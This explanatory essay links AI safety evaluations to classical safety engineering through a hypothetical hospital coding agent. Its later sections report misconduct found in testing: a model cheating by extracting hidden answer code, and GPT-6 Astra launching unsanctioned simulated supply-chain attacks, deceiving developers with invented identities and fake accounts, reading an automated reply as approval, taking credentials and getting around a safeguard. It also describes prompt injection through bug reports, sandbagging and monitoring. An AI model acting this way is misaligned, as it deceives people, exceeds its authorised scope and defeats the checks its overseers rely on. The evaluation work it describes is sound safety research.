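# AI safety evaluations and classical safety engineering: how test results can support claims about deployed systems

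## What safety engineers ask and what AI evaluators measure

AI safety evaluations test an AI model's dangerous abilities, its tendency to behave harmfully, and the protections around it. AI developers and outside institutes run them, mostly before a model's release. Safety engineering is much older and has its roots in fields such as aviation, railways and nuclear power. Safety engineers start with the harm they want to prevent, work back to its possible causes, and argue in a document called a safety case that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

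Safety engineers and AI evaluators have begun to share a vocabulary. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their safety policies, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a critique of how AI researchers have taken up the idea. But an evaluator's result describes a model, while a decision to deploy concerns a working system and the people around it. Using the result to support that decision requires an argument whose terms both fields use in the same way.

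### Losses, hazards and requirements

In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses a coding agent to work on its appointment software. A coding agent is an AI model with tools that let it write, run and install programs. The hospital's agent reads requests from a queue, edits the source code, runs automated tests on a practice copy of the software, and deploys changes to the live server. It also has a password to the appointment database. The hospital's software engineers write most of the requests, and booking clerks add bug reports to the same queue. An engineer on duty must approve any change to the database's structure, but the agent deploys all other changes without approval. An outside company supplies the model over the internet and updates it from time to time. Patients and clinicians never deal with the agent, but they depend on what it does.

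Here, "model" means the trained network, and "system" means the model together with its tools, instructions, safeguards, users and operators. The hospital is worried about the system, but most of its test results will be about the model.

A loss is an outcome that the people with a stake in a system want to prevent. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to one method of hazard analysis, counts leaks of sensitive information as losses, alongside death and injury. In the hospital example, the two losses are a patient coming to harm from missed treatment and someone reading patient records without authorization.

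A hazard is a state of the system that, together with conditions around it, can lead to a loss. Leveson and Thomas illustrate the difference between a hazard and a loss with a chemical plant. If the plant releases toxic material and the wind carries it away from people, there has been a hazard but no injury. The distinction reflects what engineers can influence, which includes the release but not the wind. A hazard must also be a state that nobody wants the system to enter. "Aircraft too close to another aircraft" is a hazard, but "aircraft in flight" is not, even though an aircraft in flight can crash, because aircraft are meant to fly.

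Risk is how likely a loss is, taken together with how severe it would be. A safety requirement (Leveson and Thomas speak of a constraint) is a testable condition that the system must meet so as to prevent or contain a named hazard. Writing one is often a matter of turning the hazard round. For the illustrative hospital, the first pass might read:

- **Hazard 1:** the live software omits, or shows wrongly, an appointment that a clinician has ordered. This can lead to missed treatment.
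- **Requirement 1:** after every change, each appointment must match the clinician's order in patient, clinic and time; if one does not, staff must learn of it before the appointment falls due.
- **Hazard 2:** the live software lets someone without authorisation read patient records. This can lead to disclosure.
- **Requirement 2:** after every change, only authorised staff may open a record; if anyone else does, the software must cut off access and alert the engineer on duty.

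These lines deliberately don't mention AI. Leveson and Thomas want analysts to state a hazard without naming its cause, because naming a cause too early makes it easy to overlook others. A tired human programmer could produce either hazard, and the requirements would be the same.

### Safety is not reliability

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who co-wrote the handbook, had earlier argued against the belief that a system is safe if its parts do not fail. Her *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, and safety as the absence of accidents. Her best-known case is the Mars Polar Lander. As the spacecraft descended, its landing legs unfolded and their sensors produced spurious signals, which was normal for those legs. The onboard software treated the signals as a touchdown, exactly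 as its engineers had specified, and shut off the descent engines about 40 metres above the surface. The spacecraft crashed even though every part had met its requirements. A system that is reliable as a whole can also be unsafe. For example, a chemical plant can make its product on schedule for years while leaking toxins into the neighbourhood.

A system can also be unreliable but safe if its designers made it fail into a harmless state. Suppose the illustrative agent gives up on two requests in five and leaves the live software unchanged each time. It would be a poor tool for the hospital but a safe one, as long as none of the abandoned requests was an urgent repair. People can also be unreliable but safe. Leveson points to operators who prevented accidents by ignoring the prescribed procedure, and to others, at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, whose adherence to their instructions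 led to an accident.

A score on a coding benchmark is usually the share of tasks that a model completes to specification, which is much closer to a measure of reliability than of safety. An agent that carried out 99 out of 100 requests exactly as written would still remove the wrong appointments if a clerk had described the wrong ones.

### Two orders of work

In classical safety engineering, engineers identify the losses they want to prevent, derive the hazards that could lead to them, and turn those hazards into requirements. They then design the system to meet the requirements, verify that it does, make the case that the remaining risk is acceptable, and monitor the system in operation. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), or MIL-STD-882E, sets out eight elements in nearly the same order. The first six cover documenting the approach, identifying hazards, assessing and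 reducing risk, and verifying that the risk has been reduced. The last two require someone with the authority to do so to formally accept the residual risk, which remains after all measures, and engineers to keep managing risk for the rest of the system's life, including its disposal.

The American list omits the safety case, a British practice that the nuclear industry formally adopted in 1965. The UK Ministry of Defence defines it as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Engineers are supposed to start the safety case when development begins and maintain it until the system is retired. It comes late in the sequence because that is when it should be complete enough to judge.

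For hospital software, the duty also falls on more than one organisation. In England, the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management* standard DCB0129 covers the manufacturer of a health IT product, and NHS Digital's companion standard, DCB0160, covers the organisation that deploys and uses it. The NHS opened a consultation on improving both standards, with a closing date of 11 September 2026. This division is awkward for the illustrative agent, because a hospital whose agent rewrites its appointment software is both manufacturing a product and deploying it.

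AI developers usually work in a different order from safety engineers. They train a model, test it for dangerous capabilities, add safeguards if the results warrant them, test again, and decide whether to release it. Company policies tie the safeguards to levels of capability, as in Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. Developers do consider harm early, when they choose which capabilities to test, because they choose them with some catastrophe in mind, such as an attack with a weapon of mass destruction. But they rarely list the system states that the design must exclude.

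Feakins and colleagues object that a developer who works this way calls a system safe because testers found nothing wrong with it at the end. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that tests such as firing birds into the engine are one step among many. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, gives a practical reason to agree, though her subject is industrial plants and aircraft. Changing a finished design is so expensive that everyone involved hopes not to find a serious problem, and assurance becomes a search for reasons to approve it. She cites the inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which found that those responsible for assurance had tried to show that the aircraft was safe when they should have been looking for what was unsafe.

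The criticism is a little too sweeping. The critics concede that some of the AI work they survey does discuss earlier stages, and *Safety cases at AISI*, a 2024 programme statement from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defined a safety case as covering a training context as well as a deployment context. Developers also have a good reason to do so much testing late, because nobody can determine a model's abilities from its design. But they can identify losses before training, even though they cannot yet know how the model will behave. The illustrative hospital could write down both of its losses, both hazards and a first version of the requirements before anyone had trained the model, and use them to decide what to test.

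### Can it, does it, can it be stopped?

AI evaluators run three kinds of test, and each kind has its own question.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when the testers try to get its best performance. For the illustrative agent, testers might build a replica of the hospital's network, fill it with fake patient records, and do all they can to get the model to reach records behind the access controls. The evaluation doesn't measure whether the agent would try to do this in deployment.

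A behaviour test, which many researchers call a propensity evaluation, measures what the model or system tends to do under stated conditions. Here the testers would give the agent ordinary requests, leave an administrator's password in a configuration file, and count how often the agent uses the password to finish a job faster when nobody has urged it to.

Safeguard tests measure whether the protections meant to prevent or stop harmful use or action hold under attack or pressure. Testers might plant hidden instructions in a bug report, or play an agent trying to push through a harmful change, and see whether the permissions, the engineer's review and the alarms catch it. If these safeguards catch every attempt, the result is reassuring only to the extent that the attackers were skilled. According to AISI, the failure of a red team (a group whose job is to break a protection) counts as evidence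 if there are separate grounds for thinking that the team was capable and had every incentive to succeed.

One kind of result cannot substitute for another. A model may be able to break into patient records but never do so in ten thousand ordinary requests. A model that is very bad at breaking in may still leak records regularly, by writing patients' names into an error log that everyone in the building can read.

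### From a capability to a loss

A capability is something a model can do if someone or something sets it to the task. It is not in itself a hazard, because at least three other conditions must hold before the system enters a hazardous state. The model must have access to something it could damage. Something must trigger the action, whether a malicious user, an unclear instruction or a behaviour left over from training. And a barrier that would have stopped the action must be missing or broken.

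In the illustrative hospital, the chain could start with an agent that is able to write a command that deletes rows from a database and has access because it holds the password. A clerk asks it to remove "old duplicate bookings", but its rule for spotting duplicates also matches patients who come in every week for the same treatment. The approval rule covers only changes to the database's structure, so no engineer reviews the deletion, and no automatic check compares the appointments before and after. The live software then omits appointments that clinicians have ordered, which is Hazard 1.

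Even so, nobody has yet come to harm, and harm may still be avoided if a nurse keeps her own list or a patient phones to ask why no reminder came. *Engineering a Safer World* describes two ferry voyages in which the same hazard led to different outcomes. In 1987 the *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. It was moving fast in shallow water, and no bulkheads divided its car deck, so the water that came in ran to one side. The ferry capsized and 193 people died. A few years earlier, a sister ship had sailed from Dover to Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and arrived without incident. That arrival was not evidence that a ferry could safely sail that way, and a month without harm at the hospital would be no better evidence that the agent is safe.

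Feakins and colleagues define a hazard more broadly, as any potential source of harm, and their worked example lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities as a "hazardous event". Under that definition, a dangerous capability can count as a hazard. The narrower definition is more useful for design because a capability, like an aircraft being in flight, is often something the system needs to do its job. The hospital wants an agent that can alter the database, so a requirement forbidding that would make no sense. It can instead forbid a live system with appointments missing, and then look for every route to that state.

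Some of those routes involve no dangerous capability. The deletion above came from ordinary skill and a misunderstanding, and a less able model might have made the same mistake more often. Evidence that a model lacks some ability is therefore strong when the harm requires rare skill, but nearly worthless when carelessness is enough to cause it. AISI used such evidence for harms that require rare skill in 2024, when it judged that existing models lacked the capabilities for certain severe outcomes, such as an irreversible loss of human control, and that capability evaluations were enough to support that argument. It added that much more capable models might need other kinds of argument.

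### What AI strains in the classical method

Engineers writing a classical safety case generally assume that they have a written specification, a set of known failure modes, behaviour that stays the same for the same inputs, and a configuration they can freeze after approval. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that nearly all of these assumptions fail for modern AI. Developers train a model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next fragment of text, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and discover afterwards what it can do. Its behaviour varies with the wording of a prompt and with the tools and documents around it. An outside supplier can also change the model without telling anyone. If the supplier updated the illustrative hospital's model on Tuesday night, Monday's test results would apply to a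 different system from the one in use.

Safety engineers have dealt with unpredictable systems too. Lee and colleagues grant that traditional safety cases already cover probabilistic risk, human operators, incomplete information and drift in operation. The American military standard has explicit provisions for drift. *Element 8 "Manage Life-Cycle Risk"*, as reproduced by AcqNotes, requires programme offices to keep looking for hazards after a system enters service, to take account of changes in its users, software, interfaces and missions, and to make sure that the people who manage risk hear of such changes. Leveson observes that accidents usually follow a change of some kind, and that operators who supervise automation make mistakes because they are confused about what state the system is in. Long before language models, ordinary software had weakened the assumption that failure modes are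 known. In MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*, she says that exhaustive testing stopped being possible once systems contained a significant amount of software.

The missing specification is the harder problem. According to Leveson, conventional software causes losses when it does what its developers intended but the intention was wrong for the setting. An investigator can find the faulty requirement and correct it. A trained model, however, may do something that no one intended and no document rules out. Strictly speaking, this is not a failure, because failure means not meeting a requirement, and without requirements any behaviour is acceptable. The model's reliability is also undefined until someone specifies what it is supposed to do.

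A hazard can be defined even when the model has no specification. For example, if a model removes an appointment from a hospital's live software, the missing appointment is a hazardous state, and the hospital can write a test for it today.

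## Capability evaluations: what a model can do

Most of the tests that AI developers run before a release measure whether the model has an ability that would make some catastrophe possible, regardless of who uses it or what they connect it to. Such an ability is further back in the chain that leads to a loss than a missing appointment, which a hospital can look for in its own software.

### From a feared harm to a score

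Building such a test takes six decisions, which the hospital example can illustrate on a small scale. The testers start with a harm scenario in which an outsider hides instructions in a bug report and uses the agent to steal patient records. They then look for the bottleneck, the step at which attempts of this kind usually fail. Writing a bug report and copying an open file are easy, but getting past the access controls on the records is hard, so the test should concentrate on that step. Because an attempt on the real system could expose patients' records, the testers use a proxy task, a safe task that stands in for the dangerous one. Here, the task is to reach the fake records in the replica of the hospital's network.

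The next step is elicitation, in which testers try to bring out the model's full ability. They give the model good tools, let it work for a long time and try several ways of instructing it. They also ask the supplier for a version that doesn't refuse, because a refusal would look like an inability in the results. Then they decide how to score the attempts. They might count an attempt as a success if the model retrieves a particular fake record, and note how far it got if it fails. Finally, before seeing any results, they choose a threshold. The hospital might decide that one success in fifty attempts is enough to treat the model as able to break in and to restrict the agent's access.

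A mistake in any of these decisions may not show in the score. If the testers' copy of the network lacks the monitoring software that would lock out a real intruder, the test has poor construct validity, meaning that it does not measure what the testers claim. If they pick a bottleneck that an attacker could avoid, the model's failure there would not prevent an attack. Google DeepMind tries to avoid the second mistake by tracing the main routes to a severe harm and identifying the smallest set of capabilities that a model would need to follow them. That set defines one of its Critical Capability Levels, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of developers' policies by a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

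### Exams, hacking exercises and a laboratory

The quickest proxy for a model's capability is an exam, such as the sets of biology questions in LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that these sets test factual knowledge and short tasks on a screen, but not the manual skill that laboratory work demands. Experts also wrote the questions, in terms that a novice might not know to use. Exams also become outdated quickly. LAB-Bench appeared in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on its questions about correcting laboratory instructions, close to the score of about 79% that human experts achieved with internet access, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* (January 2025).

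Agent tasks require the model to act. In a capture-the-flag challenge, for example, it must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. To calculate it, METR gives the model over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. Cheating complicated this measurement in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting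 a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

METR's standard practice is to count cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding those attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks and raised the estimate to 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, well beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

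In a safety argument, the lowest figure is the least cautious. It counts cheating as failure, which can understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated on a task may also have been able to do it honestly. The highest figure probably overstates its ability, since finding an answer key is a different skill from writing the program. METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" level for AI self-improvement, but it relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but the time-horizon test did little to support it.

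### A simulated network

Capture-the-flag challenges test skills one at a time, whereas a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network that a model must take over in 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In each attempt, AISI let the model read and write a total of up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text).

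In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could easily be luck. But the newer checkpoint also completed AISI's second network, "Cooling Tower", which no model had done before, so some of the improvement was probably real.

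AISI concluded from the April result that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks, provided someone had already got it inside and directed it to attack. The simulated network had no defenders and lacked security tools that real companies often have, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

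### A trial with novices

Unlike these tests, a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025 involved human participants and directly measured how much AI models helped them. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. The researchers gave 77 of them AI models and the internet, and the other 76 only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that together represent the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless stand-in, of a type that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Nobody gave the participants a protocol or told them which materials to use. The developers' safety filters on the AI models were off.

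Three of the tasks made up the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. The AI models made no detectable difference on this main measure.

That is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. They calculated that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers also found signs that AI helped modestly. Participants with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance) and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied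 the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4. The plausible range was from 0.74 (meaning AI lowered the chance of success) to 2.62.

The trial shows that a good exam score can overstate how much a model helps a beginner. The models often produced wrong DNA sequences, and many novices couldn't get the models' best answers. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

### Where developers draw the line

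Developers can use a capability score to decide whether to release a model only after someone has set a limit on how much capability is acceptable. Nine of the twelve developers whose policies METR compared in December 2025 had set capability thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two, High and Critical. A model reaches High in a field if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before deploying it. A model reaches Critical if it creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development as well.

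A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if, without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks of every severity. It also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a high-level goal.

No single test measures anything so broad. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company starts with evaluations of proxies and sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model may have reached a threshold. A high score doesn't establish that the model has reached it. OpenAI also considers evidence from human experts and outside evaluators, and makes what it calls a holistic judgement.

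OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it concluded that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have met those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tried the model on a hardened browser and operating system. It found new flaws in both, and used them to break out of the browser and to give an ordinary user account full control.

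This is good evidence that Astra can do very advanced work, but it covers few targets. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, while the expert-led tests that OpenAI described involved one browser and one operating system. OpenAI relied on judgement to make up the difference, and if it erred, it was towards requiring more safeguards.

Anthropic relies on judgement more openly. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, names four thresholds but does not specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed them. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and the second if it could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to make a new one. Another threshold, for automated research, is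 crossed if models could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at up to five times the cost, or if they roughly doubled the pace of AI progress.

The remaining threshold concerns AI systems that could carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences. Unlike the others, it depends partly on how a system is used, because it applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. A safety engineer would recognise this attention to use, which means that the same model could be covered by the threshold in one organisation but not in another.

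Version 3 of the policy, which Anthropic introduced in February 2026, also changed what follows from crossing a threshold. The company used to promise safeguards that would bring its own models' risk down to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, where it wants developers to make a "strong argument" that the risk is low. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, on balance favours honesty about the constraints on acting alone over commitments that a company won't keep in practice. For evaluators, the change means that a test result no longer triggers a fixed response, and someone has to use it in an argument about the risk.

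### Why failing proves less than passing

Mythos Preview took over AISI's test network, which proves it has that capability even though seven other attempts failed. Ten failures and no successes would have been much weaker evidence that the model lacked it. A model that succeeds one time in four will still fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time, and an attacker can make more than ten attempts.

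A success needs checking too, since the model may have cheated or remembered the answer. It also shows only that the model can do what the task required, so when the task is an easy proxy for a dangerous capability, failure becomes more informative than success. A model that cannot answer textbook questions about viruses is unlikely to be able to guide a novice through making one, but a perfect score on those questions doesn't show whether it could.

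An evaluator needs four premises to conclude from a model's failure on a test that it cannot cause a harm, and all four have become harder to defend. The premises are that the tasks covered the routes to the harm, the elicitation was strong, users will not get more out of the model than the testers did, and the model's abilities fall short of what the harm requires by some margin.

"Cooling Tower" illustrates the problem with coverage. AISI designed it to test attacks on operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. Mythos Preview failed the test in April because it got stuck in the office network that came first, so the failure is little evidence of its skill with industrial machinery. The trial with novices also left out parts of the process, because the researchers supplied a working laboratory and the participants never had to acquire materials. In the hospital example,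 a test of breaking through access controls would miss an agent that got in by asking a clerk for her password.

The clearest measurements of elicitation concern token budgets. AISI found that no model could complete "The Last Ones" on fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every attempt at 10 million would have wrongly reported that no model could complete the task. According to The Decoder, about 8% of the institute's cyber tasks required more than 10 million tokens, and success rates on software tasks rose by about 25% when the budget went from one million to ten million.

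A token limit understates a model's ability most on long tasks, which are usually the ones that matter most for safety. AISI limits its shorter cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest of these tasks on every attempt. With the limit removed, it also solved the sixth on every attempt. On the simulated network, performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so even that budget did not reveal the model's full ability. More tokens would not help if a model were sandbagging (underperforming on purpose).

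Whether users will do better than testers depends partly on the users' skill. The novices in the trial had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded an image for analysis, though a photograph of a cell culture is an obvious thing to ask about. A skilled and patient attacker would get more out of the same models. An inability argument has to hold for the most capable people who might want to cause the harm, but this kind of trial measures how well the average beginner does. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case. Users also have more time than testers, and they can connect a model to better tools after its release. OpenAI therefore treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use.

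The remaining premise, the margin, has to cover any errors in the other three, and it shrinks as models improve. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. At that rate, if a model could complete tasks half as long as a dangerous attack requires, a successor would be able to carry out the attack within five months. The wait can be shorter. A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished "Cooling Tower" about a month after its predecessor had failed. OpenAI allows for a margin by treating a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule that out, as it did with Astra in August.

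The illustrative hospital can therefore use published results to show that a model has a dangerous capability, but not to rule one out. If its supplier's model has taken over a simulated company network, the hospital should assume that the agent could attack the hospital's network if someone directed it to, and limit the agent's access accordingly. If the model failed, the hospital still needs to know how hard the testers tried and whether the supplier has updated the model since.

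### When models start to pass

For several years AI companies mostly relied on inability arguments, which hold that a system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. They rarely set out the four premises, and they hardly needed to while models did badly at nearly everything. Models fell so far short of being able to cause the harm that weak elicitation or an overlooked route to harm made little difference. As models improved, that margin narrowed and the arguments depended more on the other premises, just as longer and more varied tasks made those premises harder to establish. In the January 2025 article, Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, predicted that inability arguments would fail within a year.

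He was roughly right about biology. Anthropic put stronger safeguards on its models in May 2025 as a precaution, and by February 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly. Anthropic (2026) called this a "zone of ambiguity" because the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that it was high either. The company had supported the trial with novices in the hope of more conclusive evidence, but the outcome was ambiguous. By the time such a study is finished, developers have also released more powerful models than those it tested.

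In cybersecurity the argument lasted a little longer. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026 and reached its Critical finding about Astra seven months later. In automated AI research the argument still held as of METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, but the basis for METR's confidence had changed. In an earlier report on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR could support its finding of low risk with a measured time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, and the top of the range was under six hours. For GPT-5.6 Sol it had three incompatible estimates and a trend line.

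Once a capability test has shown that a model can do something dangerous, repeating the test cannot justify releasing the model. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after declaring that it could attack well-defended systems without a person guiding each step. In its *Safety overview* (2026), the company argued that Astra is harder than its predecessor to trick into giving forbidden help and better at staying within its authorised scope, and that monitoring adds further protection if the model itself misbehaves.

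## Hazard testing: harmful behaviour and failing safeguards

Hazard testing uses behaviour tests and safeguard tests designed around a named hazard. Testers work out how a particular system could enter an unwanted state, create conditions that might lead there, and watch whether the model moves towards that state and whether anything stops it. For example, testers would need a behaviour test to check OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra keeps to its authorised scope, and a safeguard test to check that monitoring would catch the model if it strayed.

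Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, a set of recommendations dated 13 November 2026, makes a similar distinction. It defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, as opposed to its specific capabilities. The definition covers users who want something harmful and users who mean well but ask for something risky, such as the right dose of a drug. The clerk who wants duplicate bookings removed from the illustrative hospital's software is in the second group.

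### When the stronger model behaves better

A model that is more capable of causing harm can be less inclined to cause it. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, hardened it, and did not build in a route of attack. Astra took control of the target systems in every run it completed, at a median cost of $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network had no human defenders, and a mistake in its router settings gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not reflect public deployment, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Still, Astra could clearly do more damage than Sol if someone told it to.

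The two models ranked in the reverse order on one of OpenAI's own behaviour tests. Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an account of the published results by the software security company Socket.

Suppose the hospital in the example had to choose between Astra and Sol. An attacker who took over the agent could do more harm with Astra. Without an attacker, Sol would be more likely to exceed its instructions if OpenAI's result held in the hospital's setting, but that is a big assumption. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Before the end of that month, AISI published a behaviour test in which Astra did much worse than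 Sol.

### How AISI tested Astra's behaviour

To build a behaviour test, evaluators choose a scenario, tell the model what it may do, run the scenario many times and decide what counts as a failure.

AISI based its scenario on recent incidents, including one in its own testing. In these incidents, AI agents told only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation took unsanctioned actions, including attacks on real targets outside the evaluation. The institute wanted to know whether Astra would do the same, and in particular whether it would carry out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people install. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the testers used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the whole scenario, so nothing Astra did could reach a real computer. They also turned off Astra's cyber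 classifiers, the filters that should block this sort of activity, to see what the model would attempt if nothing intervened.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects, all of them simulated.

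Astra may have attacked simulated internet targets because its instructions left the boundaries unclear. AISI therefore rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed such attacks, so unclear wording cannot explain all of them.

Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Some of those attacks might not have happened if a person who could refuse had answered. The illustrative hospital requires an engineer's approval for some changes, so it has reason to check what the agent receives when that engineer is unavailable.

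A test that counts only completed attacks makes a model that tried and failed look better behaved than it was, because completing an attack requires skill as well as willingness. Completed attacks are the natural thing to count for a hospital worried about losses, but a developer who wants to know whether training has changed a model's inclinations would do better to count attempts.

### What the rates predict

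AISI measured the 29.2% rate in a situation it chose, where earlier models had misbehaved. Few users ever put a model in that situation, so the figure is not the rate of attacks in ordinary use. To predict that rate, the hospital would also need to know how often its own work creates a comparable opening and how often the safeguards would fail to stop what followed. Two invented numbers illustrate the calculation. If one job in a thousand created such an opening, and AISI's rate held there, the agent would attempt something comparable in about three jobs in ten thousand. If safeguards stopped nine attempts in ten, an attempt would get past them in about three jobs in a hundred thousand.

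An OpenAI simulation gives an idea of how much the setting matters. Socket reports that across 54,218 tasks, the simulation produced 34 flags of severity three or higher for Astra, or about one per 1,600 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. The flagged actions would worry a hospital. Astra extracted a service's credentials and used them to read Slack messages, altered a deployment script to get around a safeguard, and bypassed an application's access controls to create users directly in its database.

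Astra received fewer flags than Sol overall, but more for searching for credentials. A buyer who looked only at the total would prefer Astra. The example hospital should look at the credential searches first, because its second hazard is unauthorised access to patient records.

OpenAI says its alignment evaluations as a whole show that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. This finding and AISI's result can both be true, because the two organisations tested different situations. A hospital cannot treat either ranking as a fixed property of the models. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, adds that each step in widening a test, from a model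 to a system and then to several agents, introduces more sources of variation.

AISI regards the main limitation of its test as simulation awareness, meaning that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs that its surroundings were not real. The institute still concluded, from the transcripts and the earlier incidents, that the model could possibly attempt the same thing outside a simulation. That possibility is reason enough for anyone who gives Astra a security task and an internet connection to contain it as if it might leave the permitted area.

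Anyone who repeats these rates also needs to state the test conditions. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, an article on how developers report test results, says readers should be able to see what the testers evaluated, which protections were on, and what uncertainty remains. If a report left out that AISI had turned off the classifiers, 29.2% would look like the rate for the product customers use.

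### Testing the safeguards

Testing a model's behaviour with its safeguards turned off does not show whether those safeguards would have worked. OpenAI says that safeguards for a model with Astra's cyber skills must protect against both malicious users and unauthorised action by the model itself. Testing them against each of these threats requires a different kind of attack.

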